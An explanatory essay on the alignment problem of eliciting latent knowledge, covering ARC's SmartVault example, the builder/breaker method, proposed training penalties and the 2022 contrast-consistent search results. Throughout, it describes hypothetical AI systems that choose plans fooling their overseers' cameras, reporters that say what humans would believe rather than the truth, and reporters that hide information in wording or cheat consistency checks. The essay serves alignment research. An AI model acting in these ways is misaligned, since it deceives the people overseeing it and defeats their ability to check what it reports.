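# Whether progress on eliciting latent knowledge depends on new ideas or on more experiments

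## What is the problem, and what would it mean for it to be short of ideas or of experiments?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The task is to train an AI system to report what it knows, even about facts its trainers cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Researchers still disagree about whether progress depends on a new idea or on more experiments.

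In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use "latent" to mean hidden from the people asking the questions. One of their examples is Neptune. Astronomers had inferred the planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but none had observed it until September 1846, when Johann Galle looked through a better telescope. An AI system may likewise have an instrument that the people asking lack. It may also have the same data as they do but extract more information from it. For example, a drone and its operator may receive the same laser-scanner readings, which the drone's software can turn into shapes and distances but the operator can't interpret.

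### The diamond and the camera

ARC's standard example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. Its sensors and moving parts can work together in ways that no person can follow, so an AI system operates them. The core of that system is a predictor, a neural network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would record next if the vault carried them out. People rate predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings. A search procedure then tries many sequences of actions and picks one whose predicted video should earn a good rating.

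This loop depends only on a video of the diamond, not on the diamond itself. A plan that keeps thieves out earns a good rating, but so does one in which someone swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or feeds the camera a false picture. In the simplest version, from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The system can choose such a plan without malice, because it searches for plans that produce good-looking videos.

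Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install more cameras but would not rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat every sensor at once. They also want to avoid a situation in which a machine searches for ways to fool its owners while the owners keep adding cameras.

The predictor has to take the photograph into account to predict the footage correctly once it covers the lens; otherwise it would predict footage of a robbery. So the information is somewhere in the predictor. If people could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get the answer that the predictor's calculations support, they could reject the plan without understanding how it worked.

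Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge and rely on clear cases instead. The signs they look for include a feature of the computation that reliably tracks the fact in question, and a predictor that does better at its task because of that feature. The taped photograph example clearly shows these signs. The evidence is weaker for real language models, but *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that these estimates improve with scale.

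### Two reporters with the same score

As a neural network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Any information the predictor has computed about the lens must be in its activations, but no label shows where. ARC's starting proposal is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. Experimenters often use a probe instead, which is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property, such as whether a statement is true. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the statement as true if the total passes a threshold.

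The reporter needs training too, but nobody can supply correct answers about plans that nobody understands. The obvious approach is to train it on easy cases. Developers would have a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens and answer questions about it. They would then adjust the reporter until its answers match the human answers, and hope that it keeps answering honestly when the plans get harder.

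Two very different reporters would match those answers. The direct translator answers from the predictor's model of the world. If that model records what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the points that the diamond occupies and converts them into a phrase such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The human simulator uses only the information a person would have, which is the video and the list of actions. It works out what a human evaluator would conclude from them and gives that as its answer, regardless of what else the predictor has inferred.

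Consider how the two would answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in five situations.

| What happens in the vault | What people see | Can people check the answer? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the diamond stays put | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and tampers clumsily with the camera | Obvious tampering | Yes | No | No |
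| A thief takes the diamond and the camera shows a perfect forgery | The diamond | No | No | Yes |
| An incomprehensible plan keeps the diamond safe | The diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

Training uses only situations that people can check. Let h(x) be the answer that people give in situation x, and t(x) the answer that the predictor's own picture supports. Training adjusts the reporter to reduce a loss, which in the simplest case is the number of training situations in which the reporter's answer differs from h(x). Suppose the predictor and people are both right about these simple situations. Then h(x) and t(x) agree on every training situation, so the reporter that gives h(x) and the one that gives t(x) both have a loss of zero. The forged footage doesn't affect the loss, because no one can label it. Adding more situations that people can check would leave both losses at zero.

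The bottom two rows of the table describe two worlds with identical footage, in one of which the diamond is gone. ARC's *ELK prize results*, the write-up of a contest for solutions, also discusses this pair. A human simulator works from what people can see, so it has to give the same answer in both worlds.

All this assumes flawless labels. If people get even one training answer wrong, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator, because it reproduces the mistake while the direct translator is penalized for giving the correct answer. With perfect labels, Astral Codex Ten likens the outcome to a coin flip. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor already computes what is happening and translation may be the most natural way to use that computation. But they see no guarantee that gradient descent, the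 procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce the loss, would produce it.

### A modest question and a demanding guarantee

ARC restricts the problem to what it calls the narrow version, in which the questions must already make sense to the person asking and the answers must be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was going on. "Is the diamond in the room?" qualifies. A reporter does not have to explain new concepts or settle borderline cases.

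Christiano and colleagues use examples to show what the reporter must explain and what it need not. Suppose Bob says that the capital of France is Paris, and the reporter has to explain why. If someone has hollowed out part of Bob's brain and installed a tiny machine that makes him say "Paris", then "he learned it at school" is plainly false, and a reporter that gives this answer has failed. Suppose instead that Alice asks Bob for a random number, and he picks 7 because tiny machines have nudged his neurons towards it. The reporter may then answer "chance", because people had no better account of such choices to begin with. Similarly, an AI system that understands viruses need not teach germ theory to people who believe that bad air causes influenza.

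The narrow version is still difficult. An AI system might represent the world as constantly changing physical fields, with no chairs in it. If someone asks whether this is the chair that stood here a minute ago, the system should say yes, unless someone has replaced the chair with a lookalike. This is a case of ontology mismatch, in which a model's concepts do not correspond to human ones. In its announcement of the 2021 report, ARC identifies the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

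The questions are modest, but ARC wants a strong guarantee. It seeks a worst-case solution, a method that works however training happens to shape the model's insides. The method fails if there is even one coherent way for a predictor to work that would lead the method to a human simulator, however unlikely that sort of predictor is. The system with a reporter must also take about as much computation to train and run as the system without one, and predict about as well. That rules out simply keeping the AI system weak enough for people to follow.

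Christiano and colleagues set such a high bar because they worry that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also suspect that the worst case may be easier to work on, because researchers can use very simple imaginary models and don't have to wait for experimental results.

Collin Burns, who led early experiments on reading truth from activations, takes a "non-worst-case" view of a closely related problem in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*. Real networks often have useful internal structure that no theory guarantees, and Burns sees no reason not to use it. A method could therefore succeed by Burns's standard but fail by ARC's, so what would bring progress on ELK depends on which standard is used.

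### Two ways of being stuck

A problem is idea-limited if no existing proposal is good enough, so more experiments with those proposals would bring little progress until someone has a new idea. It is experiment-limited if promising ideas already exist and progress depends on testing and refining them until one works.

A shortage of ideas and a shortage of experiments can look much the same from inside the field, since the results so far are disappointing in both cases. A counterfactual helps to separate them. To find out what limits AI companies, Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, imagine a company with the same total computing power as an ordinary one, but with a fiftieth of the working time, a fifth of the staff and no researcher of above-median ability. They guess that the ordinary company would need at most about a tenth of its own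 time to match what the slow company achieves. If so, computing power alone does not set the pace, because both companies have the same amount. They also discuss a reason for caution, which is that whether an input is scarce may depend on how much of it there already is. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its water grows far less wheat, but a hundred times the water helps very little.

Suppose two research fields work on ELK, both starting from today's models and proposals. The first runs ten times as many experiments as now, on more models and with more careful variations, but tries no new kind of proposal. The second runs as many experiments as now and gets one new idea, meaning a way of training or reading a model that nobody has yet written down. Some years later, we compare how close each has come to a reporter that gives the right answer about the forged footage, and gives it because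 the predictor's own representation of the scene supports it. ELK was idea-limited if the second field has made progress and the first has not, and experiment-limited if the first has come a long way without a new idea.

New ideas and more experiments might both achieve little. Burns guessed that the language models of 2022 might represent only roughly what a human would say is true. A separate representation of what the model itself takes to be true might appear only in later, superhuman systems. If so, a researcher probing the 2022 models could find only the first representation, and would need a more capable model to find the second.

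Some contributions are also hard to classify as ideas or experiments. Burns thought that attempts to recover superhuman knowledge were "bottlenecked on good evaluation setups". Such a setup is not a new elicitation method, but more runs of the old experiments would not produce it either. It seems fairest to count it as an idea about how to experiment, separate from ideas about how to elicit knowledge.

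How much the busy field would gain depends on what experiments can do for a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes many roles for experiments, and three of them apply to ELK. An experiment can rule out a proposal, choose between proposals, or suggest a new one.

The most straightforward use of an experiment is to rule out a method. A researcher trains a reporter on easy questions, then asks it a hard one whose answer the researcher knows but has withheld, and sees whether it fails. A single clear failure is enough to refute a claim that the method works in the worst case, while even a thousand successes leave open how well it would work on another model.

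One way to choose between proposals is a crucial experiment, which Francis Bacon hoped could settle by itself which of two rival hypotheses is correct. The ELK equivalent needs a situation in which the direct translator and the human simulator disagree, and someone who knows the truth. Researchers can arrange this by withholding something they know from the evaluator, but they can't do so for facts that nobody knows. Anthropic, on its Alignment Science Blog, accordingly places ELK among the hard-to-supervise tasks, in contrast to problems such as deception, for which public benchmarks exist.

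An experiment's design can also rule out the observation that matters. Physicists originally built one particle detector to respond only to events that produced a muon, a heavy relative of the electron. The weak neutral currents they later wanted to find produce no such muon, so the detector could not have registered them. The physicists changed the design only after others had explained forcefully why neutral currents mattered in theory. Similarly, an ELK experiment in which the evaluator can check every answer cannot show what happens when the evaluator can't check.

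Experiments can suggest new proposals, which complicates the comparison between the two fields, because some of the busy field's extra experiments might prompt the idea it lacks. The history of the muon shows how this can happen and what it may require. Physicists had observed some particles that produced showers and others that penetrated matter, and they thought the showers were the puzzle. Then Oppenheimer and Carlson calculated that electrons passing through matter should produce showers. The penetrating particles now needed an explanation, and they turned out to be muons. Physicists had already observed the anomaly, but they needed the calculation to recognize which of their observations was anomalous.

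ELK is a useful problem for this test because researchers have pursued it both on paper and through experiments. ARC has worked on paper, dropping any strategy for which someone can describe a plausible failure, while EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* project and Burns have worked with actual models. Researchers also disagree about which approach can succeed. Burns suspects that the incidental properties of real networks will be very helpful and possibly necessary, while Christiano, in *Returning to ARC* (2026), would not bet that watching alignment methods break down will inspire the ideas needed to fix them.

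## How does ARC test a proposal without running it?

ARC's researchers test a proposal by trying to describe a case in which it would fail. They present this as a game in which a builder proposes a way to train a reporter and a breaker looks for a way it could go wrong. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* compares the game to the ordinary method of philosophy and treats it as cooperative because the safety researchers who play it share a goal.

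### The rules

Christiano and colleagues divide each round into five steps.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as training the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, which describes how the predictor and people might each reason about the world.
3. The builder says what the wanted reporter, the direct translator, would do in that case.
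4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce instead.
5. The builder may object that the case is implausible. The breaker then has to supply more detail, and the builder looks for a contradiction in it or argues that training would produce the direct translator after all.

If the objection succeeds, the breaker needs a new test case. If it fails, the builder needs a new strategy, though the builder can often revise the description of the desired reporter first. The game can end with a strategy that nobody can break on paper, which researchers would then start testing in practice. It can also end with a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and makes the players doubt that ELK is possible.

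Most rounds start with a loose idea, such as "label only the examples we are sure about", which could become many different training procedures. The breaker tries to defeat all of them at once. If that is hard, the builder fills in details to give the breaker something more specific to attack. Either player can demand more precision at any time, and a counterexample that nobody can make precise doesn't count.

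The breaker often begins by assuming that "you get what you train for", a phrase from *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement. The breaker imagines a model that chooses its answers purely to minimize whatever loss the builder has written down.

A wrong answer is not enough for the breaker to win. Christiano and colleagues set three conditions:

- **The model understands the question.** It is enough if the model can predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case that helps to clarify the words.
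- **The answer is plainly wrong.** A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original makes "the diamond is still there" plainly wrong. Someone who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years does not, because people could argue about whether it is still the same diamond.
- **The model knows that the answer is wrong.** The best evidence is a model that correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while its reporter denies that the event happened.

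### Two Bayes nets

In most rounds the breaker uses the same simplified test case, in which the predictor and people each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, called nodes, in which an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has a table of how likely its values are, given the values of the nodes that point to it. A small net for the vault could have the nodes "the diamond is on the pedestal" and "someone has hacked the camera", with arrows from both to "the camera shows a diamond".

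A net is easy to use forwards, by choosing values at the top and working down. Inference, which goes from an observation back to its likely causes, can be very hard in a large net because so many combinations of causes could explain what the camera shows. In the tiny net, footage of a diamond makes both a real diamond and hacking more likely. If the diamond then turns out to be there, hacking becomes less likely again, because the diamond already explains the footage.

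The predictor's net contains the actions, the first part of the video, the second part, and many nodes in between. The predictor fixes the known values, infers the others, and outputs the second part of the video. If it predicts video of a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must appear somewhere among the values it infers. The direct translator computes each node of the human net from the relevant nodes of the predictor's net. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, then does inference in the human net.

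A worst-case solution has to work for every possible predictor, so one consistent counterexample refutes it, even an unrealistic one. Christiano and colleagues agree that their example of a predictor that works as one large Bayes net is simplified, and no real network is likely to work that way.

ARC also doubts that the messiness of real networks would help the builder. A real predictor probably does something like Bayes-net inference at least some of the time, and it would be odd if a method worked on messy predictors and failed on tidy ones. But ARC thinks messiness could delay a failure, so a method that fails on a pure Bayes net with a billion parameters might work on real networks until they reach a trillion.

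### Better labels

In the opening round, the builder trains the reporter on easy questions and the breaker replies with the human simulator, which has the same loss as the direct translator. The builder now needs labels that a human simulator would get wrong. The builder can get them by having a person operate the vault, try to fool observers, and then say what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and plans to use 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that nobody has touched the camera. A reporter that copies the observer's reasoning now gives a wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

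But a person devised the trick, so other people could understand it. The breaker describes a reporter that uses only human concepts but applies them more thoroughly than any person would, checking all hundred weaknesses. This reporter misses the trick only if the predictor has missed it too, and then the direct translator is also wrong, so the two reporters have the same loss again. They differ only later, when the vault's AI system finds an attack that depends on physics people don't know. For example, it might corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to any engineer. The thorough human simulator has no concept for such an attack and reports that all is well.

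If the problem is that people don't know enough, AI assistants might teach them. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean all the ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading books to running experiments, and assistants could speed these up. Better-informed people could then devise and label plans that would defeat a reporter limited to today's human knowledge. Researchers have proposed several ways to train such assistants safely, including debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, which breaks a hard task into pieces small enough for people to check. The breaker assumes for the sake of argument that all of this works.

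The breaker objects instead that the proposal may need too much computation. Gradient descent makes any change that improves a network's predictions, while science relies on changes that people can understand, so science may need far more computation to reach the same knowledge. For example, training a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could take much less computation than training a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. A solution to ELK is allowed only a little more computation than the predictor alone uses, and it may reach that limit while the predictor still contains knowledge that people lack. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people possible within the limit would then pass its training but miss attacks that those people couldn't recognize.

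Christiano and colleagues admit that this counterexample is plausible but not proven. They did not see how to argue that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, but a builder might still show this.

The builder's next proposal, imitative generalization, lets people benefit from gradient descent directly. A procedure searches for the change to the human Bayes net that would let people predict the videos best. People then adopt the changed net and use it to operate the vault and label the results. The builder hopes to find the best net that the available compute allows, even if ordinary science would never have found it.

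This helps only if the new net still has nodes such as "diamond" and "robber". The breaker supposes that the best-predicting net has dropped them, a problem called ontology mismatch. A net that tracks only atoms might predict every frame of the video, but a person who adopted it could not use it to tell whether there is a diamond in the room. It would be worse if the net kept a node labelled "diamond" that now meant something else, because people might not notice.

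Understanding such a net may still be possible. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the program. Working out its rules by ourselves might take tens of thousands of years. But with the program running in front of us, we could look for the parts that correspond to familiar things, and the right match might be obvious once someone found it. A builder would still have to say how people could recognize the right match for any net. Without such a procedure, people would still have a net that predicts well and no safe way to get answers from it.

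Christiano and colleagues use atoms as a convenient example, but they do not expect the mismatch to look like that in practice. An AI system could also reason at a higher level than people do, predicting events from principles about how ideas spread without representing what any individual believes. They worry most about mismatches too messy to describe as higher-level or lower-level. Researchers can recognize some of the computations inside a large language model but cannot recognize many others, and some of these may have no short explanation. Christiano and colleagues could not say whether matching up the two nets was 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty of ELK. Much of the rest might come from predictors that train their own models or search for plans.

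### Penalties on the reporter

None of these labels separates the two reporters, so the builder turns to how each one computes its answers. The training loss becomes

L = E + λR

where E measures the reporter's errors on the training questions, R is a penalty on some feature of its parameters or computation, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. If the labels are perfect, the direct translator and the human simulator both have E = 0, and the one with the smaller R has the lower loss. The builder is looking for an R that is always smaller for the direct translator.

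Complexity is a natural thing to penalize. A human simulator has to contain a complete model of how people understand the world, while a direct translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms. The builder can widen this difference in complexity by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. But the length of a definition depends on how much the predictor's net differs from the human's. If the predictor works with solid objects, the definition of "a person in the room" may be short. It gets longer with each step down to molecules, atoms and fields, while the model of human understanding stays the same size.

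Christiano and colleagues made this precise with the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. The imaginary people see only the number of live cells in each block of a thousand by a thousand, and they infer objects from how these totals change. One kind of object, for instance, adds five to the count and moves diagonally. To find it, the direct translator has to store the object's exact pattern of cells. As objects get larger, the stored patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells, while the rules people use to describe the objects' behaviour grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is the simpler reporter.

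#### The time penalty in numbers

The builder can penalize computation time instead. A human simulator has to do inference in the human net to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred.

An example with invented numbers shows where this fails. Suppose inference in the human net takes a billion steps, regardless of the predictor. Suppose also that a typical answer depends on one in every thousand of the predictor's nodes, and that the direct translator spends one step on each of those. If the predictor has P nodes, the direct translator takes P/1,000 steps to produce a typical answer.

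| Nodes in the predictor | Steps to translate | Steps to simulate a human | Reporter with the lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10 million | 1 billion | Direct translator |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion | 1 billion | Neither |
| 10 trillion | 10 billion | 1 billion | Human simulator |
| 1,000 trillion | 1 trillion | 1 billion | Human simulator |

With the smallest predictor, the penalty for translating is a hundredth of that for simulating a human, but with the largest it is a thousand times that for simulating a human. Changing λ doesn't change either ratio, because λ multiplies both penalties equally.

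The weak point is the assumption that simulating a human always takes a billion steps. Many real-world inference problems are extremely hard, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, so exact inference in a realistic human net is infeasible. A human simulator can only approximate it, and may need more computation to match the direct translator on harder questions. The direct translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done.

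Suppose the builder found training questions that made the human simulator use a thousand times as much computation. The break-even point in the table would move from 1 trillion nodes to 1,000 trillion, and the breaker could respond with a still larger predictor. So the builder needs questions for which the human simulator's computation grows as fast as the computation needed for translation when the predictor gets larger.

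Christiano and colleagues say that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones, because they could not rule out a clever set of questions of this kind. The Alignment Research Center made the same exception in its contest announcement. Entrants had to assume that a human questioner can't think of questions that force the human simulator to do hard inference, but they could look for a trick for generating such questions.

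The breaker can still reply that both reporters may fail on the hardest questions, like the encrypted message, so those questions would give neither an advantage. But the builder may not need a complete win. If the fastest reporter used direct translation for even one of its steps, training would have produced a direct translator somewhere inside it, and Christiano and colleagues think producing one is probably the hardest part of the problem.

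#### Late variables and many predictors

The predictor computes what happens in the vault before it computes what the video will show. Suppose a robber steals the diamond and puts a fake picture in front of the camera, and the picture later rips. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator has to wait for the predictor to compute the rip, because the rip determines what people will believe. The builder therefore penalizes the reporter for all the computation behind every activation it reads. The penalty also has to cover the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest without penalty.

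To break this strategy, the breaker imagines a more careful robber, who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out and so first tampers with the camera to make it show the diamond whatever happens. The predictor can then conclude that people will think the diamond is safe before it has worked out whether the theft will happen. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. It then says that the diamond is safe, even if the robber goes on to take it.

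The builder also tries to exploit a direct translator's dependence on one particular predictor. A direct translator might detect the diamond by checking whether nodes 38 and 187 of the predictor's net have the same value. It would then produce gibberish with a predictor that used those nodes for something else. A human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents these in the same way. The builder therefore adds a penalty that rises with the number of predictors a reporter works with.

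A bad reporter can escape this penalty by storing a description of one particular predictor. Before each answer, it checks one random detail of the actual predictor against that description. If the detail doesn't match, it answers nonsense, and if it does, it simulates a human. Such a reporter works with only that predictor and takes hardly any extra time. The stored description would normally make the reporter more complex, but it adds little if the predictor is simple to describe. Even an enormous predictor can be simple to describe if it applies the same few physical laws to every atom.

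However, the predictor also needs a long description of how the atoms are likely to be arranged at the start, including the atoms in people. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough to make the strategy work, but they do not consider the question completely settled.

#### Inconsistent answers

The last penalty in the 2021 report compares a reporter's answers across many situations. For example, people might notice that the reporter describes tampering in one situation but not in a nearly identical one where the tampering is harder to see. A later method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), is related to this penalty and requires a statement and its negation to get opposite answers.

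Christiano and colleagues use a numerical example to illustrate a less obvious check. Suppose the vault has a 1 percent chance of stopping a robber. The planned actions also have a feature, X, that looks harmless but gives them a 49 percent chance of forging the footage. The predictor accounts for X's effect, but people think X makes no difference and put the chance of forgery at 1 percent. The predictor therefore predicts that the diamond will look safe about 50 percent of the time.

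The direct translator reports a 49 percent chance of tampering and a 1 percent chance that the diamond is safe. It puts the chance of both at about half a percent, as expected if the two events are independent. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. A person who saw a safe diamond would find tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the human simulator reports a 25 percent chance of each. It almost never reports both together, because either one would explain the footage, whereas two independent events with these chances would coincide about 6 percent of the time. A penalty on this gap would count against the human simulator but not the direct translator.

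The breaker responds with a reporter that accounts for the checks. It starts from the human simulator's answers, predicts which patterns people would find suspicious, and changes the answers to remove them. It can even overcorrect and look more consistent than the direct translator.

To adjust in the right direction, this reporter needs information about where people's beliefs are wrong. It could get some of this information without running the predictor many times, which would take too long. Suppose the human net has N nodes and the predictor has a trillion times as many. A model with 2N nodes could identify some of the human errors, and running it repeatedly would take much less computation than one translation.

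Christiano and colleagues call their argument here "very far from watertight". They suspect that there is always some way to cheat, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. But they think it quite possible that some consistency check would make cheating much slower than translating.

ARC compares questioning a reporter to a result in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A questioner with limited computing power can verify many more claims by examining two witnesses separately than by examining one. Neither witness knows what the questioner has asked the other, so it is hard for them to lie consistently. Similarly, a bad reporter would have no information about which other situations people will compare with the present one, so answering truthfully could take the least computation.

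### Later rounds

ARC's contest required new strategies to handle all the earlier counterexamples at once. Entrants could also argue that some features of the hard cases were impossible or inconsistent with one another.

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* addresses two further hopes: that extra sensors or experiments would reveal tampering, and that hidden tampering would resemble the visible kind. The center's contest rules describe cases in which both fail. After an attack, the cameras and controls might be connected only to a simulation of the vault that would convince any person, so no later experiment would reveal the tampering. The actions that lead to hidden tampering might also have nothing in common, in human terms, with those that lead to obvious tampering.

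Some entrants relied on the idea that small changes in the world should lead to small changes in the answers. ARC illustrates this with a robber who raises a fake screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing about the robbery has changed, so a penalty on sudden switches would count against it. But a predictor might describe the world in sentences, and inserting "not" into a sentence would barely change the predictor while making it describe a very different world. With such a predictor, the direct translator's answers would also jump.

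Other entrants wanted to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. The direct translator's answers contain information about what really happened, so they should be more useful than a human simulator's. The breaker replies that a bad reporter could encode the same information in its choice of words. The builder can strip out the wording and require consistent answers. The bad reporter then has to encode the information in its answers about facts that the video doesn't constrain, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

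ARC treated these two replies differently. It thought the breaker could essentially always use coded wording, so a proposal that failed to coded wording got only an honorable mention. Hiding the code in unconstrained facts required a further pessimistic assumption about the world, so proposals that failed only at that point won prizes. This roughly grades counterexamples by how much the breaker has to assume.

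### How close is this to proof?

Mathematicians who don't know whether a conjecture is true often alternate between trying to prove it and looking for a counterexample. Getting stuck on a proof suggests where a counterexample might be, and failing to find one suggests why the conjecture might be true.

*How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, which draws on conversations with Christiano, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on how mathematicians approach major problems. They solve a simple case, extend the method to a few more, and notice that the method relies on some property. They conjecture that the property always holds, find counterexamples, and take the simplest one as the next case to solve. The penalty rounds are similar. The complexity penalty works when the predictor is small but fails when it is large, so every later penalty has to work for large predictors.

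The breaker's counterexamples are harder to check than mathematical ones. Anyone can verify that 9 refutes the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime, but the breaker usually tells a story about a predictor with most of the details left out, and the players have to judge whether someone could fill them in. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* describes most of the proposals in the 2021 report as "potshots", quick attempts at the whole problem that show why simple ideas fail, and recommends working more precisely. Christiano and colleagues were unusually precise about the Game of Life, for which they wrote out both reporters as short programs. They do not expect a formal definition of the problem until someone solves it.

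The counterexamples to the data strategies also show only that training could produce a bad reporter. That is enough to reject a strategy as a worst-case solution, but it is weak evidence of how the strategy would do on an actual network. Christiano and colleagues would still use several of the rejected penalties if they had to deal with a powerful AI system at short notice. They would train many reporters with different penalties and different data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering.

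A win for the builder wouldn't be proof either, because it would mean only that nobody had found a counterexample after trying hard. Rejecting one strategy after another also doesn't show that every strategy fails. Showing that would take an impossibility theorem, and Friedl and colleagues didn't publish one for a formal version of the problem until 2026.

Christiano and colleagues first thought that the core of the problem was to find any loss that would favour the direct translator over the human simulator. By the end of the 2021 report, they thought that several of their penalties could do this in the simplest version of the test case. They were no longer sure that there was a fundamental difficulty rather than a series of technical ones, and if there was, they did not think anyone had found a counterexample that cleanly captured it. The most promising problems they left open were to design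 a set of questions that would require a lot of computation from a human simulator, and a consistency check that would take too much computation to cheat. Nobody had yet designed either, so new ideas were needed before there could be anything to run.

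## What did contrast-consistent search find, and what did its critics show?

ARC considered consistency checks only in theory. A year later, Burns, Ye and colleagues tested a simple one on real language models in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Without needing statements labeled true or false, it searches for a direction in a model's activations, meaning a set of weights whose weighted sum is high for one of the two statements and low for the other. Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a language model to behave this way, so they hoped the direction would represent truth.

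### How the method works

1. Take a list of yes-or-no questions and write each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair, in which one text is true and the other false.
2. Run both texts through the language model and record its activations at the end of each.
3. Normalize the activations. The two texts in a pair differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the effect of the last word, average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract this average from each of them, then do the same with the "No" texts.
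4. Train a linear probe to turn the normalized activations of a text into a probability that the text is true. Training reduces a loss that depends only on the probe's two outputs for each pair.
5. Combine the two outputs into one answer. If p⁺ is the output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the output for the "No" text, then p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are both estimates of the probability that the answer is yes. The method averages them and answers "yes" if the average is above 0.5.

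The loss is the sum of two terms:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the confidence loss penalizes this. That loss is small only if at least one probability is close to zero.

The table gives the loss for four probes on the question "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", to which the answer is no. They are a good probe, one that always gives 0.5, one that only detects whether a question is about arithmetic, and, in the last row, one that gives every text a probability of 0.9.

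| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks truth | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Undecided |
| Tracks whether the question is about arithmetic | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Always 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | Undecided |

The loss excludes the two probes that treat both texts alike. But the arithmetic probe, which would answer "yes" to any sum, right or wrong, has the same loss as the good probe.

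Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ also leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues describe a way to settle this without labels. In their evaluation, however, they tried both readings and kept whichever was more accurate on the test questions, so no probe could score below 50 percent.

### The results in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six language models, including T5, GPT-J and UnifiedQA, on ten datasets. The questions covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of news articles, the endings of short stories, common sense and reading comprehension. They took 1,000 examples from nearly every dataset, with equal numbers of each answer.

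"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" compared contrast-consistent search (CCS) with two alternatives. The first was to ask the model directly and take the answer it gave the higher probability, after correcting for any general preference for one answer. The second was a probe trained with the correct labels, treated as a ceiling. The averages exclude one model, T0, because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, asking directly gave an average accuracy of 67.2 percent, CCS 71.2 percent and the labelled probe 83.7 percent. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt.

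Most of the four-point gain came from T5, where accuracy rose from 58.8 to 71.5 percent. The average gain on the other four models was a little under two points, and with RoBERTa, CCS did two points worse than asking the model directly.

A direction learned on one dataset often worked on others. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 percent accuracy on other tasks, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that models may have a general representation related to truth. Such transfer would be hard to explain if each probe had learned a quirk of its own dataset.

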